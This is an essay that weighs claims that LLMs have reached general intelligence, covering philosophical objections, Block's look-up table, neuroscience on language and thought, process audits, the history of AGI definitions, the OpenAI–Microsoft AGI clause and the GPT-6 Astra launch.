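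In a reader comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling a body is a human cognitive ability, then the alien may be intelligent, but it does not meet their definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't cognitive, or that a system can lack it and still do "almost all" cognitive tasks. Either answer might work, but they would need a reason for it other than that LLMs have no bodies. Otherwise they could use "almost" to excuse anything the machines do badly, and their standard would be as adjustable as the ones they complain about.

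Will Conner, another reader commenting there, thought that the charge of anthropocentrism missed the point. As he understood the objection, a system needs a body that lets it receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, but that body need not be human. Many people are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. He also objected to comparing Hawking to a brain in a vat, since Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. Hawking's case shows that someone can keep a great intellect after losing most movement, which refutes the claim that intelligence always needs a capable body. But because he grew up able to walk and speak, his case provides little evidence about whether intelligence could develop without such a body.

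#### Autonomy

Chen and colleagues accept that the LLMs of early 2026 did not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically acted only when a user gave them a task. They argue that intelligence doesn't require this kind of autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but that we shouldn't confuse it with intelligence just because people have both.

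Conner, who stressed that he was no expert, thought this dismissed a serious position almost without argument. According to that position, a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them as things change. Even if autonomy and intelligence are different things, general intelligence may still require autonomy, just as fire requires oxygen.

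The Oracle gives some support to Chen and colleagues' view, because it seems intelligent to most people who imagine it. But a commenter at Leiter Reports replied that people imagined the Oracle as having divine purposes of its own and merely choosing to wait for questions. Similarly, we don't ask a soldier who only follows orders to prove that he could set himself a goal, but we assume that he could, so the absence of a demand proves little. Chen and colleagues don't seem to have answered either Conner or Story.

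#### Learning efficiency

Children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is as good a player as someone who took one.

That is true of chess. But if both masters took up a new game, most people would expect the fast learner to do better at it, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new games. Teachers judge pupils this way too, calling a child bright partly because she picks things up quickly, so I think the charge of a double standard is weakest here. A related doubt predates LLMs' recent successes. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score need not imply any general ability to reason.

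Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a better reply in their 2023 essay, where they point out that a trained model can learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. If the objection is that LLMs can't learn quickly, it may be fairer to compare a trained model with an adult facing the same new task than to compare an untrained model with a baby. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, would probably not accept this. She thinks the disparity in early learning is so large that the baby must be recognising a pattern, while the LLM learns through the sheer amount of data. But even if she is right about how each of them learned, how well the trained model learns now is still an open question.

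#### Hallucination

LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, which they often assert confidently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had gone further, saying that a machine with none of these flaws, including the ones people share, would be a superintelligence.

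No person could meet a demand never to make things up. But Freschi argues that LLMs make different kinds of mistakes from people, because an LLM that goes wrong has picked the wrong statistical association and can make errors that no person would. Another Daily Nous commenter proposed a more specific standard, based on whether errors are predictable. The commenter says a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong, and bets that her errors would match her warnings, whereas an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". That claim about LLMs may well be too strong, but someone could test people and models on it in the same way.

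#### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. Some critics say that LLMs lack one because they learned from text. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen under different conditions. A system that can predict what would happen to a soufflé if the cook opened the oven early has, to that extent, a model of soufflés. They add that language is a compressed record of human knowledge about reality, and that LLMs can apply what they extract from it to tasks such as suggesting biology experiments.

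We would test a person's understanding of soufflés the same way, so here the essay treats people and machines alike. Ali Hasan, another Daily Nous commenter, noted that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument and that the essay does not address the conflict. Someone who followed rules for answering questions in Chinese could presumably answer questions about soufflés too.

Brian Leiter raised a more practical doubt in the comments on his blog, Leiter Reports. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or other reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. LLMs learn from the opinions, and he says law professors have found them deciding cases more like law students than like judges. One reader replied that this looked like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right to me, since law students are ignorant in the same way and we don't doubt their general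 intelligence.

### Hypotheses that retreat

Chen and colleagues criticise hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond what machines have achieved. They call such hypotheses "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of quotations from their essay, gives the full sentence.

The charge fits one objection especially well. Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" say the models only recombine patterns from their training data, and so must fail on truly new problems. Suppose a model solves a problem that nobody had published. A critic can say the problem resembled older ones, so it was not truly new, and predict that the model will fail on a newer one. If this happens often enough, "new" comes to mean whatever models haven't solved yet, and the prediction can no longer turn out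 wrong.

A dispute at Leiter Reports shows how easily sceptics could retreat. One commenter argued that LLMs can interpolate (fill in between examples they have seen) but can't extrapolate beyond them. On this view, they could write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but not an original proof or "Eleanor Rigby". Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples, because LLMs represent text in spaces with so many dimensions that virtually everything they do with a new input counts as extrapolation, and because nobody can easily say what the distribution of their training data is. If so, "LLMs only interpolate" is false on one reading and very hard to test on the others. A sceptic who relies on it should say in advance what would count as extrapolation.

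But a reasonable person also retreats after losing an argument. Someone who said that LLMs would never solve olympiad problems has to give that up, and may then say, perhaps correctly, that they still can't do some harder kind of mathematics. It would be dogmatic to lose one prediction after another and stay exactly as confident in the next. A computer-vision specialist who commented at Leiter Reports, by contrast, said that LLMs had already done things he would once have assumed required human intelligence. He still suspected that they were near their limits, but having been wrong once, he no longer trusted his ability to predict. He did make a specific prediction, though. Another commenter had reported that LLMs asked to draw a possum and label its body parts placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The specialist thought that this was probably an engineering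 problem and expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

The charge also requires that some individual retreated, because a group's standard can rise without anyone in it changing their mind, as it did among the hundred imagined sceptics. Several of the objections above don't imply that machines will fail at any particular task. Someone who thinks that general intelligence requires a body or goals of its own can accept every exam result without retreating.

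Supporters of the claim don't agree on the standard either. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that models which got simple sums wrong had already achieved AGI. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, commenting on the Nature essay at Leiter Reports, thought that LLMs had had human-level intelligence for more than two years. If they are right, olympiad medals were never needed. Chen and colleagues can reply that the medals are extra evidence, and that nobody has to say which piece was enough. But without a threshold, a sceptic can just as easily say that the evidence is still not quite enough.

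Agüera y Arcas and Norvig allow for changing the tests. They distinguish empirical criticisms, which say that a method won't work, from prescriptive ones, which say that a system must also be built in a certain way. Passing a well-constructed test refutes an empirical criticism. They reject prescriptive criticisms because the test should be sufficient by itself, "and if it is not, the test should be amended". They say that critics who devise tests on which models still do badly are doing useful work, but suggest that the critics wait a few weeks before using the results to call AI "hype".

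## The case that fluent language exposed weak tests

A person who stops trusting a test after a machine passes it may be correcting a mistake. On this view, conversation was a good sign of thought only while every fluent speaker was a person. A stranger who can talk sensibly about taxes and grief can almost certainly also plan a journey and notice a contradiction, because in people these abilities nearly always occur together. Nobody had much reason to ask whether talking required the other abilities or merely accompanied them until engineers trained machines on a large part of everything people have written.

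### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument that good conversation isn't enough to show intelligence comes from Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block notes that two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagines a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

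The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It can go on like this for the whole hour and reply sensibly whatever the interrogator says. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

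Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself roughly estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list needs about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent.

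That reply works against the definition, but it limits the argument's force against Chen and colleagues. Their Nature essay uses behaviour as evidence of intelligence and does not define intelligence as behaviour, although Patrick Lin, commenting at Daily Nous, thought it depended crucially on behaviourism, the doctrine Block was attacking. Since Block's machine cannot exist, it offers no rival explanation for what a real machine does. Even if each of the 405 billion parameters in Jones and Bergen's LLaMa model could store a whole conversation, the model would hold only a tiny fraction of Block's list, so it must have some way of handling conversations that nobody stored.

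Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Block quotes, thought the task of intelligence was to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". So perhaps we should call a machine intelligent if it replies sensibly without an impossibly long list. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his main point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the machine.

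He also suggests, more practically, that people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match most people might need just a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. This is closer to the worry about GPT-4.5, which relied on a persona to pass, than the giant list is. John McCarthy had mentioned a look-up machine in passing as early as 1956, so nobody invented the worry to explain away GPT-4.5.

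### Knowing how the answers were produced

In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used the look-up table against Chen and colleagues' view that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge people. He replied that we know different things about people and machines. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we credit other people with it because we have good reason to think they are doing something similar. It matters that someone has a normal human brain and isn't getting the answers from a phone. An examiner who collects candidates' phones isn't showing bias, because doing so protects the value of their answers as evidence.

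Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that a pear grew on a tree, but not if many people have been making convincing imitations. Suppose a shopper cannot tell wax pears from real ones by sight. If she calls every pear real, she will be right 99.9% of the time when one pear in a thousand is wax, but only half the time when half of them are. Looking has become a worse test only because there are more fakes, so it would be silly to accuse her of moving the goalposts when she starts squeezing the fruit.

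Maudlin would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved much as we did. When another commenter asked whether a machine that worked very differently from us could ever persuade him by its results alone, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not". He added that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe.

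That last claim assumes what is in dispute, since Chen and colleagues deny that LLMs are unintelligent. The fruit comparison supports only the claim that a good answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine built to give good answers. How much weaker depends on what else the machine can do and on what we know about its workings. We can investigate both, just as the shopper can squeeze the pear or cut it open.

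*AI and the human mind*, Vannacci's 2026 letter to Nature, makes a stronger argument, based on how LLMs work. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that LLMs operate by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without appealing to intelligence, and that establishing AGI would require showing behaviour the mechanism could not fully explain.

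No machine could meet that standard, because some mechanism will always account for what a machine does. People might not meet it either if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could say that human intelligence needs no proof, since we get the concept from people. But that would exempt people because they are human, whether or not anyone can explain their brains.

"Predicts the next token" also describes what a model does but not how it does it. A model that predicts the last line of a correct calculation might have seen that calculation before, or it might do the sum. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". He and Vannacci can both be right, because engineers know exactly how they trained a model but know much less about the computations it learned.

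### The reply in Nature

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake better and better approximations of intelligent behaviour for intelligence, and that people have weakened the definition of AGI. In the preprint of their reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they accept that LLMs have solved some open problems in mathematics, but say that even impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

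The three argue, in part, that models trained for benchmarks can do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. The first result is especially strong evidence, because a doctor who names the right disease without the test results that should settle it has reached the answer some other way.

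Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so slow growth might reflect how slowly firms change more than how intelligent the machines are.

The main argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. But to find out what a pigeon can't do, we have to give it harder tasks, so when behaviour on one test is misleading, the solution is often more tests.

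Quattrociocchi and his co-authors go too far when they write that similar behaviour by itself gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. They also say that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark performance. If so, and systems without general intelligence sometimes do badly on benchmarks, strong performance must raise the probability of general intelligence at least a little.

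As direct evidence of a difference in process, the reply cites *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi also co-wrote. According to the reply, models often matched human evaluators' verdicts on news sources but used different criteria, and they answered confidently where people held back. But the study compared the models with both experts and lay people, and only the experts' verdicts were close to the models'.

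In the first part, six models classified 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The researchers compared the results with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose evaluators score sites by explicit rules. Each model classified as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. Two models also classified as unreliable about a third of the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable.

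The models did nearly as well when they saw only a site's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models must have relied largely on what they had already learned about the sites. People do this too when judging a famous newspaper, but it isn't the same as evaluating the page.

In the second part, 50 Italian adults without special expertise followed the same procedure as a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and judged the site reliable or unreliable. Of the 27 Italian sites that both groups evaluated, the system rated as unreliable 77% of those that people had rated reliable. People's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Because everyone had to choose one of the two verdicts,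 it is hard to see where people could have withheld judgment.

People and the system both put factual accuracy first, but their other criteria differed. The system usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three, while people seldom chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers look into ownership, so in this respect the system's stated criteria were closer to an expert's than the lay people's were.

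The system chose its criteria before it had read anything from the site, so it may have gone on to use different ones. Loru and colleagues say that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning deliberately, while the system was drawing on word associations from its training. That may be true, but the system also put accuracy first, so that choice can't be evidence of the difference. Chen and colleagues complain about this kind of unequal treatment.

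### How similar the processes must be

Critics who judge a system by how it works have to say how closely its workings must resemble a person's. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds solve the same problems as ours in very different ways. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. His argument excludes at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, but doesn't require any particular kind.

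Chen and colleagues don't require a human-like way of working either, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Both could accept that a look-up table isn't intelligent and that a Martian might be, and still disagree about whether an LLM is more like the table or the Martian.

Block doesn't settle that question. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and that this may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he wishes he could say more. One reasonable way to fill the gap is to require only processes whose absence would eventually show in what a system can do. A student who has memorised past exam papers does badly when the syllabus changes, so an examiner can detect the memorising from the student's answers alone. This requirement also applies equally to people and machines.

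Block himself would demand more. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so behaves exactly as you would in any situation. He thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, because it would be calculating particle paths to mimic you doing philosophy. This is harder to accept than his verdict on the look-up table. The programmers did all the table's thinking in advance, but nobody has worked out this computer's answers beforehand, and every step in your brain has a counterpart in the calculation. Someone could equally say that your brain isn't doing philosophy because it is only moving ions across membranes.

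### Language and thought in the brain

R&D World quotes Marcus as saying "the mind has parts, and different parts of the mind operate in different ways". He thinks predicting sequences is only one thing the mind does. Brain research gives some support to the idea that language is a separate part.

In a 2024 article in Nature, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by damage to the left side of the brain. Some can hardly speak or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, play chess, and work out what caused an event or what another person believes. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who had trouble working out who did what to whom when the two nouns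 in a sentence could be swapped, but who could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered.

People can also speak fluently when their other abilities are poor. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often talk fluently and have large vocabularies, although most have an intellectual disability and find spatial tasks especially hard. Their language isn't entirely typical, but anyone who judged their other abilities from a short chat would probably overestimate them.

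Brain imaging lets researchers look for the same separation in healthy people. They first find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read strings of made-up words. Then they measure how those areas respond to other tasks. The language areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond strongly to sentences but little or not at all to sums, logic problems and memory tasks. Many demanding tasks instead activate a different network in the frontal and parietal lobes, which becomes more active as the task gets harder.

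This evidence shows that adults can reason without relying mainly on their language areas. It doesn't show that anyone could learn to reason as well without ever having had language, because adults with aphasia had usually used language for decades before their injury. However, Tenenbaum, in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), notes that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language, and concludes that there is far more to intelligence than language.

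Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Fedorenko, applied this research to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are missing" and not "is missing". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and a sense of the current situation. It includes knowing that there is a problem if the keys are locked in the cabinet.

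"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" argued that LLMs' formal competence had become very good, while their functional competence remained patchy. It also warned against inferring from a system's fluency that it can think, or from its poor thinking that it hasn't really learned the language. The distinction therefore also defends LLMs against some of their critics.

The distinction helps explain why a Turing test might reveal so little. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which gave the machine few chances to fail at anything harder. Small talk does take some functional competence, because a speaker has to keep track of what has been said and judge how a stranger will take a remark.

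### From brains to models

Fluency and reasoning can occur separately in people, but we can't infer from this whether a particular model can reason. A network trained on text might learn only the patterns of language, or it might also develop ways of reasoning because these help it predict what comes next. Researchers have to examine the models to find out which.

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to identify the units in 18 language models that responded most selectively to language. They compared each unit's responses to sentences with its responses to strings of non-words. Switching off the selective units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off random units did not. The researchers also looked for units that specialised in reasoning or social understanding. They found such units in some models,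 but the results varied substantially from model to model.

In another 2025 paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' internal activity with activity in the human language network at different points in training. The similarity rose mainly as the models gained formal competence. It was less closely related to functional competence, which the models kept gaining from text alone throughout training. So the distinction between the two seems to describe something real in the models as well.

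Other researchers have reported a different division. They found internal representations of a model's unspoken intermediate steps, such as the idea of a spider when the model works out how many legs an animal has. When they replaced "France" with "China" in these representations, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. A table of stored replies would need a separate change for each answer. When they suppressed the representations, the model did worse at translation and at decoding simple ciphers but could still predict ordinary text. Translation is a language task and deciphering is a kind of reasoning, so this division is between routine and deliberate processing and doesn't match the one in the brain.

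Perhaps a model doesn't need separate parts. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, the same model, trained only to predict the future from the past, can either answer immediately from learned habits or work through a problem step by step. The human evidence can't rule this out. It shows where the brain does different kinds of work, but two regions could use the same basic method.

The models have also changed since Mahowald and colleagues wrote about them. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which means letting a system try things and rewarding what works. The researchers started with a model trained to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for getting them right and for setting out its work in a required format. They showed it no examples of human reasoning at this stage.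 Its score on an American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

This weakens Salvaggio's objection that engineers built LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought. The objection fairly describes training on text, but in this kind of reinforcement learning, a solution that looks right but ends with the wrong number gets no reward for its answer. The earlier training still matters because it includes many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning may partly have taught the model to use them better.

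*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced its answer. The written steps do contribute to the answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them, but on easier problems they may contribute little.

Tools also let the systems respond to the results of their actions. A coding agent, which is an LLM that can write and run programs, can detect when its program fails and try something else. Richardson and colleagues accept that such agents really do respond to their environment in this way.

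None of this refutes Mahowald and colleagues. They wrote that functional competence might require specialised training or separate components, and developers later added both. Their distinction has held up well, but critics can no longer cite their 2024 verdict as evidence about newer models that were trained differently. Critics have to test those models for the abilities in question.

### The same audit for people and machines

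Richardson and colleagues distinguish three degrees of similarity between a machine and a person. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, which is all that a Turing test can show. Hard equivalence means that they use the same algorithm and the same basic operations, which Richardson and colleagues consider too much to ask of anything that isn't a brain. Strong equivalence lies between these and means that the two systems share certain features of how they work on a problem, even if they implement those features differently.

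The proposed test would use four tasks to assess whether solvers try things and revise them, return to a problem over time, tolerate uncertainty, respond to the material they are working on, judge which problems are worth pursuing, answer to other people, and are changed by the work. Examiners would score people from recordings of them thinking aloud and machines from logs of their actions.

| Task | What happens | What the examiner looks for |
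|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | The question seems to have one answer but lacks the information to settle it | Noticing this, considering other ways to frame the question and not giving a confident answer |
| Interruption | New information arrives partway through | Changing the approach, or carrying on as before |
| Challenge | Someone disputes the current answer | Dealing with the objection, as opposed to giving in or just writing more |
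| Return | The same or a related problem comes up in a later session | Using what was learned, even without notes from the first session |

Some research suggests that audits like this could find differences that don't show up in scores. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rmus and colleagues, who gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and advanced AI agents. Measures of how they did the tasks could distinguish the people from the agents, even on tasks where both performed equally well.

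Centaur is a language model that its developers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models built specifically for those tasks. But it often keeps predicting the same choices when researchers remove the task's instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. Changing something that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes, as these researchers did, is a good way to investigate a process from outside.

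Richardson and colleagues have not yet run their audit on anyone, but they have used published research to classify nine kinds of AI system. They judged that most could carry out trial and revision, and that those using tools could also respond to feedback. They thought that none chose its own problems, because a person gives every system its objective. In their view, coding agents and some other systems only appear to return to a problem over time, because they rely on stored notes.

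The audit avoids one kind of double standard by giving people and machines the same tasks, but the choice of features still needs defending. Many people, for example, spend their working lives on problems that someone else chose. A person with severe amnesia might do badly on the return task, because she couldn't remember the first session and the examiner had taken her notes. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and says that such deficits don't mean someone lacks general intelligence. Richardson and colleagues also acknowledge that one solver could score higher on their features than another while giving a worse answer. A low score could therefore mean that a machine can't do something important, or only that it solves problems in an unfamiliar way.

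## The case that the bar was lowered

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complained in their reply that people had weakened the definition of AGI. The companies that build AI systems and their suppliers are the obvious ones to suspect, because they gain the most if customers and investors believe that AGI has arrived. To check the complaint, we have to compare what these companies say about AGI now with what the term meant before much money depended on it.

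### What AGI first meant

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about nanotechnology and international security. His definition, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

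In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the same term without knowing about Gubrud's paper. It was for a book by Ben Goertzel, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The book's definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied and complex problems and to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. This is probably a lower bar than Gubrud's, because it doesn't mention people and "reasonable degree" is open to interpretation.

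Also in 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*, which defined intelligence in general and not AGI in particular. They wrote their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
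- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that would simulate it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence. To get it, we multiply the expected reward in each environment by 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> and add up the results (Σ means "sum").

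The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> makes simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. An agent gets a high score only by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue would get a large reward in the one environment where it played chess, and little elsewhere.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula also has no pass mark, so anyone using it to declare that AGI had arrived would have to set one.

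### A definition about work

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that the charter's text has not changed since at least March 2019.

The charter is less demanding than Gubrud's definition in one way, because a system has to do "most" work rather than almost all of it. It also leaves out work that nobody pays for. But the system has to be highly autonomous, and it has to outperform people, whereas one that only rivalled the human brain could meet Gubrud's definition. Chen and colleagues think that general intelligence needs no autonomy, so they set a lower bar than OpenAI in that respect.

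The idea of measuring AI by the work it can do predates OpenAI. Gubrud had already required his systems to be usable in place of people, and in 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which progress would mean machines doing a growing share of paid human jobs. It is therefore hard to show that OpenAI lowered the bar in 2018, and a better question is whether the company has kept to the standard it set then.

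### What the contract required

Because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When the companies announced the partnership in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years, the deal included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

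In December 2024 The Information reported a more specific standard, according to a TechCrunch summary that Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information attributed this to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The agreement itself was not public, and the companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention any profit figure, so the threshold rests on that one report.

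If the report is right, the threshold gave Microsoft some protection, since $100 billion in profit is much harder to fake than a benchmark score. But it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could reach it by selling a narrow product to enough people, while a system that could do every job in the world might never reach it if competitors with similar systems drove prices down to cost. Because the threshold measures profit, calling it a lower bar isn't quite accurate.

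On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced terms with Microsoft under which an expert panel would verify AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, but its exclusive rights would last only until AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still had a strong reason to want AGI declared early, but it could no longer declare it alone.

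The announcement didn't say how the panel would decide. In a February 2026 joint statement quoted by Willison, the companies said the "contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, without saying what it was. If it was still the reported profit threshold, the experts would have been assessing OpenAI's earning power rather than its models' reasoning.

The panel soon lost most of its purpose. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI published the same terms in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, but neither company said so in its announcement.

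Before April, a verified finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By the time OpenAI's president made the claim that September, such a finding would apparently have changed nothing in the contract, so a wish to escape obligations to Microsoft can't explain the claim. But the claim also no longer needed a panel's agreement.

### The September declarations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there". However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy,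 cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

Brockman explained his thinking at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but this hadn't happened because people have their own definitions. He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will accept, which a survey could test. It has very little bearing on whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

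OpenAI could have offered evidence on that question with GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left it out. Companies also drop benchmarks for innocent reasons, such as earlier models already scoring close to the maximum, but a GDPval score was the obvious result to publish alongside a claim about AGI.

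The results OpenAI did publish are mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work that has several steps. None of these benchmarks is a representative sample of the economy, so we can't use the scores to measure performance on "most economically valuable work." But Astra failed more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench, so it has not obviously met the charter's definition.

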